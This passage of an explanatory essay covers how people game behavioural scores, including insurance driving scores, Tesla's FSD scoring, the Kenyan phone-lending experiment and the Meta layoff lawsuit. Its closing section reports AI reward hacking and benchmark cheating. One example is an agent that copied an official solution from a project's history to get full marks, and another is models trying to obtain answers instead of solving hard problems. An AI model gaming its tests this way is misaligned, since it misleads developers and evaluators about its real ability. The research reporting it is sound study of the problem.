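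Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied such loops in general. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the thing it predicts, as when a traffic forecast sends drivers onto another road. They prove that retraining settles on a single rule if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the rule. The other two numbers describe the measure of error that the payer tries to minimise. A large γ means the error rises steeply as the rule moves away from the best fit, and a large β means the slope of the error can change quickly when the rule or the data change. For ordinary squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit is 1, and the two columns of the table fall on either side of it.

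Retraining can take a long time to settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the result as a rate, with each round multiplying the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If ε is 0.9 in the step scheme, closing nine-tenths of the distance takes 22 rounds, or 22 years for an insurer that refits annually.

Changing the target more gradually doesn't help if ε is 1.2. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses almost the same loop, with 1 in place of 10, and proves that it diverges however small the steps are.

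The limit comes from a worst-case guarantee, so retraining may still work beyond it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using records of 18,357 people and let applicants alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. A gradual form of retraining settled when applicants responded weakly but not when they responded strongly. None of the simulated responses was weak enough to meet the condition under which that method is proven to settle.

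### When retraining goes round in circles

Retraining can also make a formula swing back and forth. If an insurer gives braking a heavy weight, drivers have a reason to game it, so the next retraining lowers the weight. Drivers then stop gaming it, braking becomes informative again, and the following retraining restores the weight. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that some problems have no stable rule for retraining to find.

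Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, in which the most informative of three behaviours was also the easiest to change, and a random half of the people found gaming ten times easier than the rest. The table shows the average squared error of each rule, first on the data used to fit it and then after people responded to it.

| Rule | Error on the fitting data | Error after people respond |
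|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| After one refit | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two refits | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After three refits | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| After 1,000 refits | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Rule designed for gaming | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The numbers were chosen to make gaming very damaging, so the size of the errors doesn't indicate how large they would be in real schemes. The first column shows that every retrained rule fitted the previous round's data well, so a payer who judged the rules by that fit would have approved each one. The rule designed to account for gaming fitted that data worst but performed by far the best in use.

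Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, makes the swings smaller. But it still takes several rounds to settle, and the result is less accurate than a rule designed to account for gaming, according to the August 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

### A stable rule can still be a bad one

A rule is stable if refitting it gives the same rule again. The life insurer's target of 20,000 steps is stable, but it is twice the number that used to mark off the top fifth of members. The same share of members still gets the discount, but they have to walk or shake their phones much more to get it.

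A stable rule isn't necessarily the most accurate one either. In Frankel and Kartik's example, repeated refitting settled on a rule slightly less accurate than the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show the same gap with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Their mathematics also applies to a bank that makes risky applicants more likely to default by charging them more.

Suppose that 70 per cent of one group would default if the forecast had no effect on the interest rate, and that each percentage point of forecast above 50 adds 0.2 points to the true risk. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, and 75 per cent default. Yet a forecast of 83 per cent has a lower average squared error, although only 77 per cent default. The higher forecast pushes more people into default, which moves the default rate further from 50 per cent and makes outcomes easier to predict. A bank that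 cared only about accuracy would prefer the higher forecast, although its customers would not.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that retraining can settle on the worst rule available. Their example has a single weight, and people respond in proportion to it. Retraining settles if the strength of this response is below 1. At 0.6, each refit cuts the weight by 40 per cent, so it shrinks towards zero, the worst possible value. The payer chooses each new weight as though behaviour would stay the same, and never discovers that a larger weight would change behaviour enough to give a better result.

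### What an extra text message costs

To anticipate how people will respond, a payer needs to know how hard each behaviour is to change. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated those of Kenyan lenders, which decide who gets a loan based on how applicants use their phones. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and the time spent in each app.

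In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment however they used their phones. In others, the researchers paid them for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, or sometimes deducted money for it. The researchers chose each participant's behaviour and rate at random, so comparing these weeks with the fixed-payment weeks showed how much the money changed each behaviour.

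The researchers assumed the same kind of rising costs as in the small model of gaming, which gives:

change in behaviour = payment per action / c

A small c means the behaviour is easy to change. The table uses their estimates to calculate how a typical person would respond to a payment of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
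| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Sending texts is easy and nearly free, but getting more people to text you takes their cooperation. A simple regression gives a rough estimate of about 25 extra sent texts a week for each cent, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than 50.

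Asking people to guess is cheaper than running an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, how Kenyans would respond to such payments. One replied that if a call cost 4 cents a minute and earned 2 cents a second, they would ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The guesses matched the measured costs only loosely (a correlation of 0.30). Even so, figures in the paper's appendix imply that, when the rule is disclosed, one based on the guesses would achieve about four-fifths of the expected gain in predicting income, but none of the gain in predicting scores on an intelligence test.

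### Giving less weight to easy behaviours

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's unpaid behaviour. The Kenyan method instead works out how people would respond to each possible set of weights, and then chooses the set with the smallest error after that response. With a single behaviour, it chooses a and b to make the average of this expression as small as possible:

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²

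Here y is the payment the person should get, x is their natural behaviour, and b is the payment per action. An ordinary regression leaves out b/c, the change in behaviour that the payment causes.

The payer can't correct for gaming by subtracting the same amount for everyone, because people differ in how much they change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th, and the differences between people were largest for the easiest behaviours. The method therefore tends to give those behaviours less weight. The table shows two rules for predicting income, in US cents per action.

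| Behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6 to 10 pm | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |

Under the standard rule, the estimated costs imply that a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week to look richer. Under the robust rule, the penalty on sent texts would lead that person to send only about three fewer. The weight on calls hardly changes between the two rules, because calls are harder to fake.

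A payer could instead drop every behaviour that is easy to game. In the researchers' simulations, this threw away useful information and, in extreme cases, left nothing that predicted well enough to use.

### How much disclosure cost

In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, a high earner. The payment followed either a standard or a robust rule, chosen at random. Participants were also randomly shown either the formula and a calculator or only the description of the person they should resemble.

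The results support the claim that people learn what to do when they are shown the formula. Across all the rules, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people could see it, compared with 38 per cent when they could not, although most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance. People who had to guess often seem to have guessed wrong, which helps a payer who fears gaming but is a problem for one who wants people to improve.

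The next table gives the final errors from the 2026 appendix. Each error is the typical gap between what a person received under the rule and what they should have received, with large gaps counting more.

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent and the robust rule's by 11 per cent. If a payer switched from a secret standard rule to a disclosed robust one, error would rise by only 9.3 per cent. The 2020 version put the increase from switching at about 8 per cent and the standard rule's increase at about 23 per cent.

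When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 51 cents lower, a difference that chance would rarely produce. When both were secret, its error was only 7 cents lower, which could easily be chance. For income alone, neither the effect of disclosure nor the difference between the rules was clear.

Results in the appendix make the 23 per cent figure less certain. They cover people whom the researchers had never paid for the behaviours in the rule they faced. In this group, the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did not appear to increase the error, although the figure for the secret rule is very uncertain. The robust rule still did better when both were public, with an error of $4.11. The evidence is therefore stronger for the robust rule's advantage under disclosure than for any exact estimate of how much disclosure increases error.

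The comparison may also overstate the robust method's advantage, because the researchers chose what to predict partly by looking for cases where the two rules differed. People also gamed the standard rule much less than the model predicted. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual $4.64, but came close for the robust rule, at $4.02. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules prone to gaming, so a payer may not need precise estimates of what gaming costs.

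### From phone use to driving

An insurer could not simply copy the Kenyan rules. They were linear and used at most three behaviours, partly so that people could read them on a small screen. They also predicted weakly, as phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income and test scores. That reduces the typical error by about 1.5 per cent compared with paying everyone the same amount.

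The stakes were small and short-lived. By the researchers' cost estimates, a typical person who responded to the disclosed standard rule for income would earn about five cents more that week. A driver facing a year's premium has more to gain and more time to learn, and an employee facing dismissal has even more.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes changing the behaviour doesn't change the outcome. That holds for texting, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer, and the 2020 version explicitly sets aside behaviours that cause the outcome. But putting the phone away while driving is easy and probably prevents crashes. An insurer that applied the method unchanged would treat the drop in phone use as gaming and give phone use less weight, so it would reward drivers less for one of the most useful changes they can make.

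To avoid this, the insurer would have to randomise what it pays for and track claims as well as behaviour. That would need far more participants than the Kenyan study, because crashes are much rarer than text messages.

### What a higher bar costs honest people

Some payers respond to gaming by demanding a higher score. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* defines the "social burden" of a rule as the average amount that deserving people would have to spend to get the right result, whether or not they decide the result is worth it.

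In the earlier example, a £100 discount was meant for drivers whose true score is at least 80, and gaming cost £10 a point. Suppose gaming instead costs some drivers £15 a point, perhaps because they work fixed shifts and can't choose when to drive. In each group, the deserving drivers have true scores of 82, 86, 90 and 94.

| Score required | Undeserving drivers who can game their way in, at £10 a point | Burden at £10 a point | Burden at £15 a point |
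|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Those starting from 70 | £0 | £0 |
| 85 | Those starting from 75 | £7.50 | £11.25 |
| 90 | None | £30 | £45 |

Raising the score needed for a discount keeps out more undeserving drivers, but it also makes deserving drivers spend more to qualify and widens the gap between the groups. If the discount requires a score of 90, a driver with a true score of 82 who pays £15 for each extra point would have to spend £120 to save £100. She will probably give up, although the insurer meant the discount for her.

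The paper proves that this trade-off is general for yes-or-no decisions, provided that looking more deserving always takes more effort. Any rule then works like a threshold for how likely a person is to deserve a good result. A payer that starts from the threshold that would be most accurate without gaming can improve its accuracy only by raising that threshold. Raising it never reduces the effort anyone needs to be accepted, and it increases the effort some deserving people need.

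Among the rules worth considering, the most accurate one therefore also imposes the greatest burden. An even stricter rule would be less accurate and more burdensome. The paper argues that most payers should choose something in between, which requires them to count costs that other people bear.

Reducing the weight on behaviours that are easy to fake can instead lower the effort people put in. In the Kenyan income example, the estimated costs imply that a typical person would put in effort worth about 2.7 cents a week in response to the standard rule, but only 0.6 cents in response to the robust one. The theorem does not apply here because the payment rises smoothly instead of depending on a single threshold. So an insurer that can reward something harder to fake may spare honest customers some effort as well as improve its forecasts.

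### Checking a few people at random

A random audit checks whether some people's records are true and leaves the formula unchanged. It burdens honest customers less than a stricter standard does. If an insurer audits 2 per cent of its customers each year, and each audit takes an hour of the customer's time, the average customer loses 72 seconds a year.

Rare audits deter cheating only if the penalty is large. Suppose faking steps saves a customer £150 a year, and anyone caught loses the discount and pays a fine. If the insurer audits 2 per cent of customers and always catches a cheat, the fine must exceed £7,350 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If it audits 20 per cent, the fine need only exceed £600. Few insurers could collect the larger sum. An employer can threaten dismissal, but then somebody could lose their job over an honest mistake.

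Evidence that audits deter gaming is limited. The random check in the Coimbatore walking trial found very few people sharing pedometers, but the trial had no comparison group that knew it would not be checked, so we can't tell whether the audits kept the number low. Liang found that lorry accidents rose just after an inspection, and rose less where inspections were harder to predict, which is more direct evidence that timing matters. Insurers that audit should therefore keep some chance of rechecking customers who have just passed.

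An audit of this kind would not catch a Tesla owner who circled the block to dilute the effect of a hard stop on their score, because that driver's record is accurate.

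## When one company's AI sets the price and judges compliance

An audit needs evidence that the insurer did not produce alone. A driver who insures a Tesla with Tesla has little such evidence, because the same company builds the sensors, writes the scoring formula, sets the premium and responds first when a customer disputes a reading.

### Who does what

Every scheme of this kind involves four roles: choosing what to measure, taking the measurement, setting the reward and ruling on disputes.

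| Role | Tesla's own insurance | Another insurer's policy for Teslas | British black-box policy | Monitored job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Tesla | The insurer | The insurer | The employer |
| Taking the measurement | Tesla's cars | Tesla's cars | A box or app, often from a contractor | The employer's software |
| Setting the reward | Tesla | The insurer | The insurer | The employer |
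| Ruling on disputes | Tesla, then a state regulator or court | The insurer, then a state regulator or court | The insurer, then an ombudsman | The employer, then an arbitrator or court |

Combining the roles has advantages for Tesla, which needs no plug-in device and can correct a sensor and a formula at the same time. Combining them causes problems when a company can gain from a wrong score. If using one of its products improves a customer's score, customers need an outsider to check that the score still predicts crashes. If the company also owns the only recording, the outsider has nothing to check the score against. When a customer complains about a faulty reading, the company can agree only by admitting a fault in its own product.

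An insurer pays its drivers' claims, so it loses money if it scores them too high. This gives it some incentive to avoid inflated scores, but the incentive is weaker if the same score helps to sell something else. Tesla sells driving software, and version 3.0 of its Safety Score rewards customers for using it.

### A perfect score for self-driven miles

The software is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives while the customer supervises and remains responsible. Under version 3.0, Tesla scores the driver's own miles with its usual formula, gives every FSD mile a score of 100, and averages the two by distance. A driver who scores 80 on her own miles and uses FSD for half her total miles therefore gets a score of 90.

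| Share of miles on FSD | Manual score 70 | Manual score 80 | Manual score 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| Half | 85 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Nine-tenths | 97 | 98 | 99.5 |

A poor driver who uses FSD for nine-tenths of her miles scores higher than a good driver who never uses it. That is fair if FSD is as safe as its score of 100 implies. In Tesla's formula, 100 corresponds to about 0.33 collisions per million miles, and the 90 assumed for a new customer corresponds to about 0.50. A score of 100 is therefore right if FSD has at least 35 per cent fewer collisions than a new customer would have on the same roads. If it has only 20 per cent fewer, the right score is about 96.

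The fixed 100 also stays the same however well the driver supervises FSD. Suppose FSD drives nine-tenths of a customer's miles and her own driving is faultless. She is so inattentive, though, that the car switches the software off every day after three warnings. Her manual score falls by 3.4 points, but her combined score falls by only a third of a point. The more she relies on the software, the less her failure to watch it lowers her combined score. Losing FSD for the rest of the trip is probably a stronger deterrent than the lower score.

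The treatment of late-night driving changed in the same way. Version 2.2 counted all miles between 11 pm and 4 am, whether a person or the software was driving. Version 3.0 measures the factors only against miles driven without FSD, so a customer can avoid the penalty for a 2 am trip by switching the software on, even though the person supervising it still gets tired.

Tesla could score FSD's driving by the same rules. Under version 2.2, the timeline of each trip showed customers the hard braking and other events that occurred while FSD was on, but Tesla left them out of the score.

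### Half price at another insurer

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade began selling a policy in Arizona that halves the price of each mile driven on FSD. With the customer's permission, Lemonade gets the mileage through Tesla's data link, which separates FSD miles from manual ones. *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) reported that the policy reached that state in June. In October Lemonade extended it to older Teslas that run a version of FSD called V14 Lite (Lemonade, 2026).

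Lemonade sets the price and pays the claims, which separates some of the roles that Tesla combines. If the discount is too large, Lemonade loses money and has no FSD sales to offset the loss. But it depends on Tesla for mileage data, and it justified the discount with Tesla's own crash figures, which show 52 per cent fewer crashes overall, 14 per cent fewer on highways and 63 per cent fewer on other roads.

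A flat discount fits those figures badly if customers use FSD on only some roads. Suppose a customer drives 500 highway miles and 500 non-highway miles a month. When she drives herself, claims cost the insurer an average of 2 cents per highway mile and 6 cents per non-highway mile, and the insurer charges 4 cents for either. These prices are invented, but the next table uses the reductions that Lemonade quotes.

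| Where she uses FSD | Expected claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $40.00 | $40 |
| Highways only | $38.60 | $30 |
| Other roads only | $21.10 | $30 |
| Everywhere | $19.70 | $20 |

The discount is about right for someone who uses FSD everywhere. For someone who uses it only on highways, the premium falls by a quarter but expected claims fall by less than 4 per cent. Customers do use FSD disproportionately on highways. In North America in 2025, highways made up 63 per cent of FSD miles in Tesla's newer cars, but only 46 per cent of the miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with modern safety features, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators. These drivers may find the software most useful on long, dull roads, and most are probably not trying to exploit the price.

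### How safe are the miles?

Tesla's European evidence is more favourable to FSD than the highway figure that Lemonade quotes. FSD cars had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with automatic emergency braking and similar features. If those reductions are real and apply to a customer who would score 90, they are enough to justify a score of 100. The figures come only from cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, so Lemonade can't infer much from them about V14 Lite.

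Tesla also warns that the comparison isn't causal. The comparison accounts for road type but not for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the manoeuvres are. A driver who uses FSD on clear afternoons and takes over in snow will make the software look safer than it is. A driver who turns it on when she is tired could make it look worse.

Outside researchers have mostly criticised a different comparison, between FSD and the average American car. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that comparing a new Tesla with a 12-year-old car doesn't show whether turning on FSD makes anyone safer, and that it would be better to compare FSD with a rival system such as General Motors' Super Cruise. According to Electrek, ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's methods for Reuters called its statistics misleading marketing. A June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's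 office to the federal road-safety regulator repeated the criticism, but it relied on the same Reuters investigation, so it is not independent evidence.

Tesla answers that comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is the most direct test, because the cars come from one fleet and record data the same way. This deals with Koopman's point about old cars, but not with the problem that drivers choose when to switch the software on.

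Some evidence from outside Tesla favours FSD. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, did more than 1,000 test runs and analysed 24 million kilometres of customers' driving, EV Wire reports. It found that about 40,000 Dutch Teslas had covered that distance "without relevant incidents" by mid-June 2026. By Tesla's formula, drivers who score 90 would have seven or eight collisions over the same distance. The result is impressive if "relevant" incidents include every collision of the kind the formula predicts, but much less so if they include only crashes that the software clearly caused.

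An FSD mile scores 100 in thick fog as well as in sunshine, but other evidence makes a perfect score look doubtful when visibility is poor. NHTSA, the American regulator, began investigating how FSD copes with poor visibility in October 2024, and has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Nine crashes among billions of miles can't show that FSD is dangerous on average.

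The best independent study of 2026 is about Waymo's robotaxis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that they had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The result is weak evidence about FSD, because FSD's record depends on a person sitting ready to take over, and a driverless Waymo has no such person. Carrier Management (2026) adds that the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available to them. The study therefore also shows what outsiders can establish when a company releases its mileage.

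Insurers disagree about when to price automated miles differently. NAMIC, a trade association for American insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before its members do so, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*. Lemonade didn't wait for that data. FSD probably prevents some crashes, but the public evidence doesn't justify the same discount, or the same perfect score, for every mile.

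### Is handing over the wheel gaming?

By the causal definition used earlier, a driver who turns on FSD to earn a discount has improved if she crashes less than she would have driving the same miles herself. Her motive doesn't matter, nor does it matter that the software did the driving. Fitting better brakes also makes a driver safer without making her more skilful.

Drivers game the score when they raise it without lowering their risk. A careful driver might let FSD handle a quiet motorway that she would have driven just as safely herself. Another might add an hour of empty road to her week to collect FSD miles scored at 100, although this is unattractive because Tesla and Lemonade both charge for mileage. A third might use FSD everywhere and stop paying attention, so that the software prevents some crashes and her inattention causes others.

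Crashes per FSD mile can't distinguish these cases. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that a credible safety case has to evaluate the human and the software together, count crashes by severity and record how often the driver intervenes. For an insurer, the natural unit of analysis is the customer, with all her claims over all her miles, including the seconds after she takes over from the software.

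The clearest test would be to offer the discount to a random half of eligible Tesla owners and compare the two groups' total claims, including those of people who never used the offer. If the discount raised FSD's share of miles from 20 to 50 per cent, and FSD halved claims on the miles it drove, claims per customer would fall by about 17 per cent. If people driving entirely by hand made 45 claims per 1,000 customers in six months, like the unmonitored customers in Jin and Vasserman's study, the insurer would need roughly 13,000 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within six months.

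Regulators might not let an insurer charge similar customers different prices at random, but the insurer could randomise free trials of the software instead. Lemonade's state-by-state launch offers a weaker test, if somebody can compare the claims of all Tesla owners in states that have the discount with those in states that don't yet have it.

### When the person is right and the score is wrong

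Suppose a driver brakes hard for a yellow light, but her Tesla's camera misses it. The exemption for yellow lights doesn't apply, so she loses points for braking correctly. Her best evidence would be a picture of the light, but the camera that should have supplied it failed. If the camera misses a light while FSD is driving, the score doesn't drop, because those miles still score 100.

Phone apps make other mistakes. Consumer Reports found, for example, that they can score a passenger as the driver. A customer who marks a friend's bad trip as one she took as a passenger makes her score more accurate, because an accurate sensor would not have counted the trip against her. This can still look like gaming, since her score rises without anybody becoming safer. If she used the same label to hide her own speeding, her score would become less accurate.

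The insurer sees the same button tap in both cases. It could look for separate evidence, such as whether the customer's phone had connected to her own car. Even honest corrections can distort the scores if only the scores that are too low get corrected. Suppose half of all drivers have scores 5 points too high, the other half have scores 5 points too low, and everyone whose score is too low gets it corrected. The average score will then be 2.5 points too high. An insurer that wants accurate prices also has to look for errors in customers' favour.

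British drivers can take disputes about their scores to a neutral body, the Financial Ombudsman Service. Its *Telematics (black box) vehicle insurance* explains how it handles complaints from people who think a wrong score has raised their premium or led the insurer to cancel their policy. The insurer has eight weeks to answer a complaint. If it doesn't answer in time, or the answer is unsatisfactory, the customer can go to the ombudsman for free.

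The Financial Ombudsman Service asks for the data behind the score, for each trip and over time, and for the insurer's checks on its accuracy. In a dispute about speeding, it may ask whether the system applied the right limit, or whether the customer was on a nearby road with a higher one. A position error of a few metres could make a customer driving legally at 65 mph on a motorway appear to be 25 mph over the limit on the road beside it.

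If the insurer was wrong, the ombudsman can tell it to refund the extra premium, or to wipe the record of a cancellation and pay the added cost of new insurance. The ombudsman can also award compensation for distress. The insurer is normally responsible for the telematics box even when a contractor runs it, so a customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

The ombudsman also asks how much weight the formula gives each behaviour, but doesn't pass this on to the customer. The insurer can therefore keep its formula secret from people who might game it, but must still justify a score to somebody independent. However, the ombudsman checks only whether the data were right, whether the insurer followed its own terms and whether the customer had a fair chance to improve. It doesn't test whether hard braking predicts that insurer's claims, so a useless measure could pass if it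 were recorded accurately and applied as promised.

### Scores that people on leave cannot earn

Twenty-six employees sued Meta in a federal court in California on 13 July 2026. They were among about 8,000 people, a tenth of the workforce, whom Meta had selected for dismissal. All 26 had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave. The complaint alleges that Meta chose people partly by keystroke and activity data, rankings of AI use and a productivity score, according to Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI*.

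They claim that many of these scores "cannot be accumulated" by somebody on leave. The law firm Carlton Fields summarises the allegation as a failure to suspend the scoring factors while people were away. An employee who takes five months' parental leave and otherwise uses AI at the average rate will finish the year with 58 per cent of the average total. Dividing by days worked would remove that gap, much as insurers divide hard-braking events by miles driven, but it wouldn't help an employee whose disability reduces her output on the days she does work.

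None of this has been proven. Meta says that people, not AI, made the decisions, and it denies using AI usage to choose whom to dismiss. The case mainly shows how hard such a claim is to test. Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals, observing that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". Without evidence to contradict Meta's account, he felt bound to accept it. The employees' lawyers replied that Meta holds nearly all the relevant information.

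The judge did order Meta to explain how it had selected four plaintiffs with work visas for layoff, according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. Miller's (2026) *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* reports that at a hearing on 24 August the judge remained unpersuaded and thought the claims were better suited to arbitration, where the employees could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

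Like most American workers, the plaintiffs had agreed to settle disputes with their employer through arbitration. Arbitration proceedings are confidential, and Wiessner quotes a lawyer for workers in other cases as saying that an employee who exposes a faulty system there cannot tell colleagues about it. If a scoring error affected hundreds of people, each might have to discover and prove it alone, even if the arbitrator were neutral.

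### What the law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, AI counts as high-risk if it assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, or if employers use it to evaluate workers or decide on promotion and dismissal. The high-risk rules don't cover car insurance, so they don't apply to a driving score like Tesla's. They may not apply to some step schemes either, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a fixed table of points.

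For systems on the list, the Act requires accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027.

Until then, Europeans must rely mainly on data protection law, which restricts decisions made by software alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, that person can ask for a human review and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a driving score that almost entirely determines a premium might qualify if the effect on the driver is serious enough.

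The court added in 2025 that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a system used their data. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. For couriers and others who find work through apps, a directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026 also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss them.

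In the United States, drivers' rights over their driving data depend on who holds it. If a data company compiles a driving history and sells it to insurers, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the driver see the file and dispute mistakes, which the company must normally investigate within 30 days. An insurer that charges more because of such a report has to tell the customer. The Act generally doesn't cover a company's records of its own dealings with its customers, so a driver may have a clearer right to correct a data company's file than a score her insurer calculated from its own app.

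Federal action has focused on the sale of such data. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order that bars General Motors from giving drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The commission had accused the company of collecting and selling the data without properly telling drivers or getting their consent. The order binds only General Motors and does not address whether scores based on the data are fair.

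California's mileage-only rule for car insurers prevents many disputes about driving scores. Insurers there also generally can't use a device to record where a car goes. Drivers may still have to dispute an odometer reading, but they don't have to argue about details of their driving, such as whether a light was yellow.

From 1 January 2027, employers must follow rules from California's privacy regulator on automated decisions about workers. They must give notice before using such technology for decisions on matters like pay or dismissal, provide an explanation on request, and offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. The rules apply only if the software replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. An employer that shows its managers a ranking and leaves the final choice to them may fall outside the rules, even if the managers nearly always follow the ranking.

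## What human gaming suggests about AI systems that pursue a score

AI systems are also trained and tested using scores. During training, software grades a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. During testing, models are compared on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. These scores are also proxies. For example, a developer who wants a working program usually rewards code that passes some automatic tests, but code that doesn't work can still pass them. An AI system is reward hacking when it gets a high training or test score in a way its designers did not want.

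### A robot and three rooms

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some way of behaving above another that is better by the true goal. If J₁ is the average true reward and J₂ the average proxy reward, some pair of behaviours π and π′ satisfies:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

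The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen equally. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, so it is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it.

But suppose the robot can clean a room on some days and not others. Plan A is to clean the attic every day. Plan B is to clean the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days in ten. Plan A scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, although Plan B gets nearly twice as much cleaning done. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can mix behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives every behaviour the same score.

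Drivers mix behaviours too, so nearly every driving score is hackable in this sense, which means only that an opportunity exists. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a stricter test, under which a system is reward hacking only if it does worse on the true goal than some baseline, such as typical human driving. By that standard, a Tesla owner who circled the block to dilute the effect of a hard stop was hacking the score only if his driving also got worse.

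*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of tasks from real software projects. An AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, had to add a feature to the program Ansible. The project's files still held a history of later changes, including the official solution. The agent searched the history, copied the solution and got full marks. The code worked, but the score was meant to measure whether the agent could write it unaided.

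### The argument from people to AI

The human evidence suggests an argument about AI:

1. People game a score when gaming is easier than improving.
2. An AI system trained or tested on a score faces the same gap between proxy and target.
3. It can search for loopholes faster and more cheaply than a person can.
4. AI systems will therefore game the same score more than people do.

### Easy cheating and hard tasks

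Monitored drivers made fewer claims, so pressure on a proxy can also improve the target. The same is true of AI training, where Skalse and colleagues describe systems whose true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a study that trained systems on deliberately imperfect proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

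AI systems do seem to cheat more when cheating is easier. Among the tasks that Luo and colleagues compared, Anthropic's Fable 5 cheated on 73 per cent of those it passed in the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, but on only 1.5 per cent of those it passed in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Much of the cheating they found consisted of looking up a solution in a project's history, which is far easier than writing one.

The difficulty of honest work also matters. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested coding models on hard problems in an environment built to resist cheating. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, and these attempts clustered on the hardest problems.

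Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked inside models for a cause of cheating. Using everyday stories about things going badly, they identified a pattern of internal activity that also grows as a model's failures accumulate on a coding task. Weakening the pattern moderately made the model Qwen cheat less, but weakening it further made Qwen misread failed tests as passes. In another model, GPT-OSS, the pattern did not distinguish runs in which the model cheated from runs in which it failed honestly, so it can't be the whole explanation.

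### A discount and a trained habit

A driver who joins an insurer's programme already has her own aims, such as saving money. The discount gives her a reason to drive differently, and when it ends, she can return to her old habits. Training, by contrast, changes an AI model itself, and the model may keep behaving as it was trained to even when nothing depends on the score.

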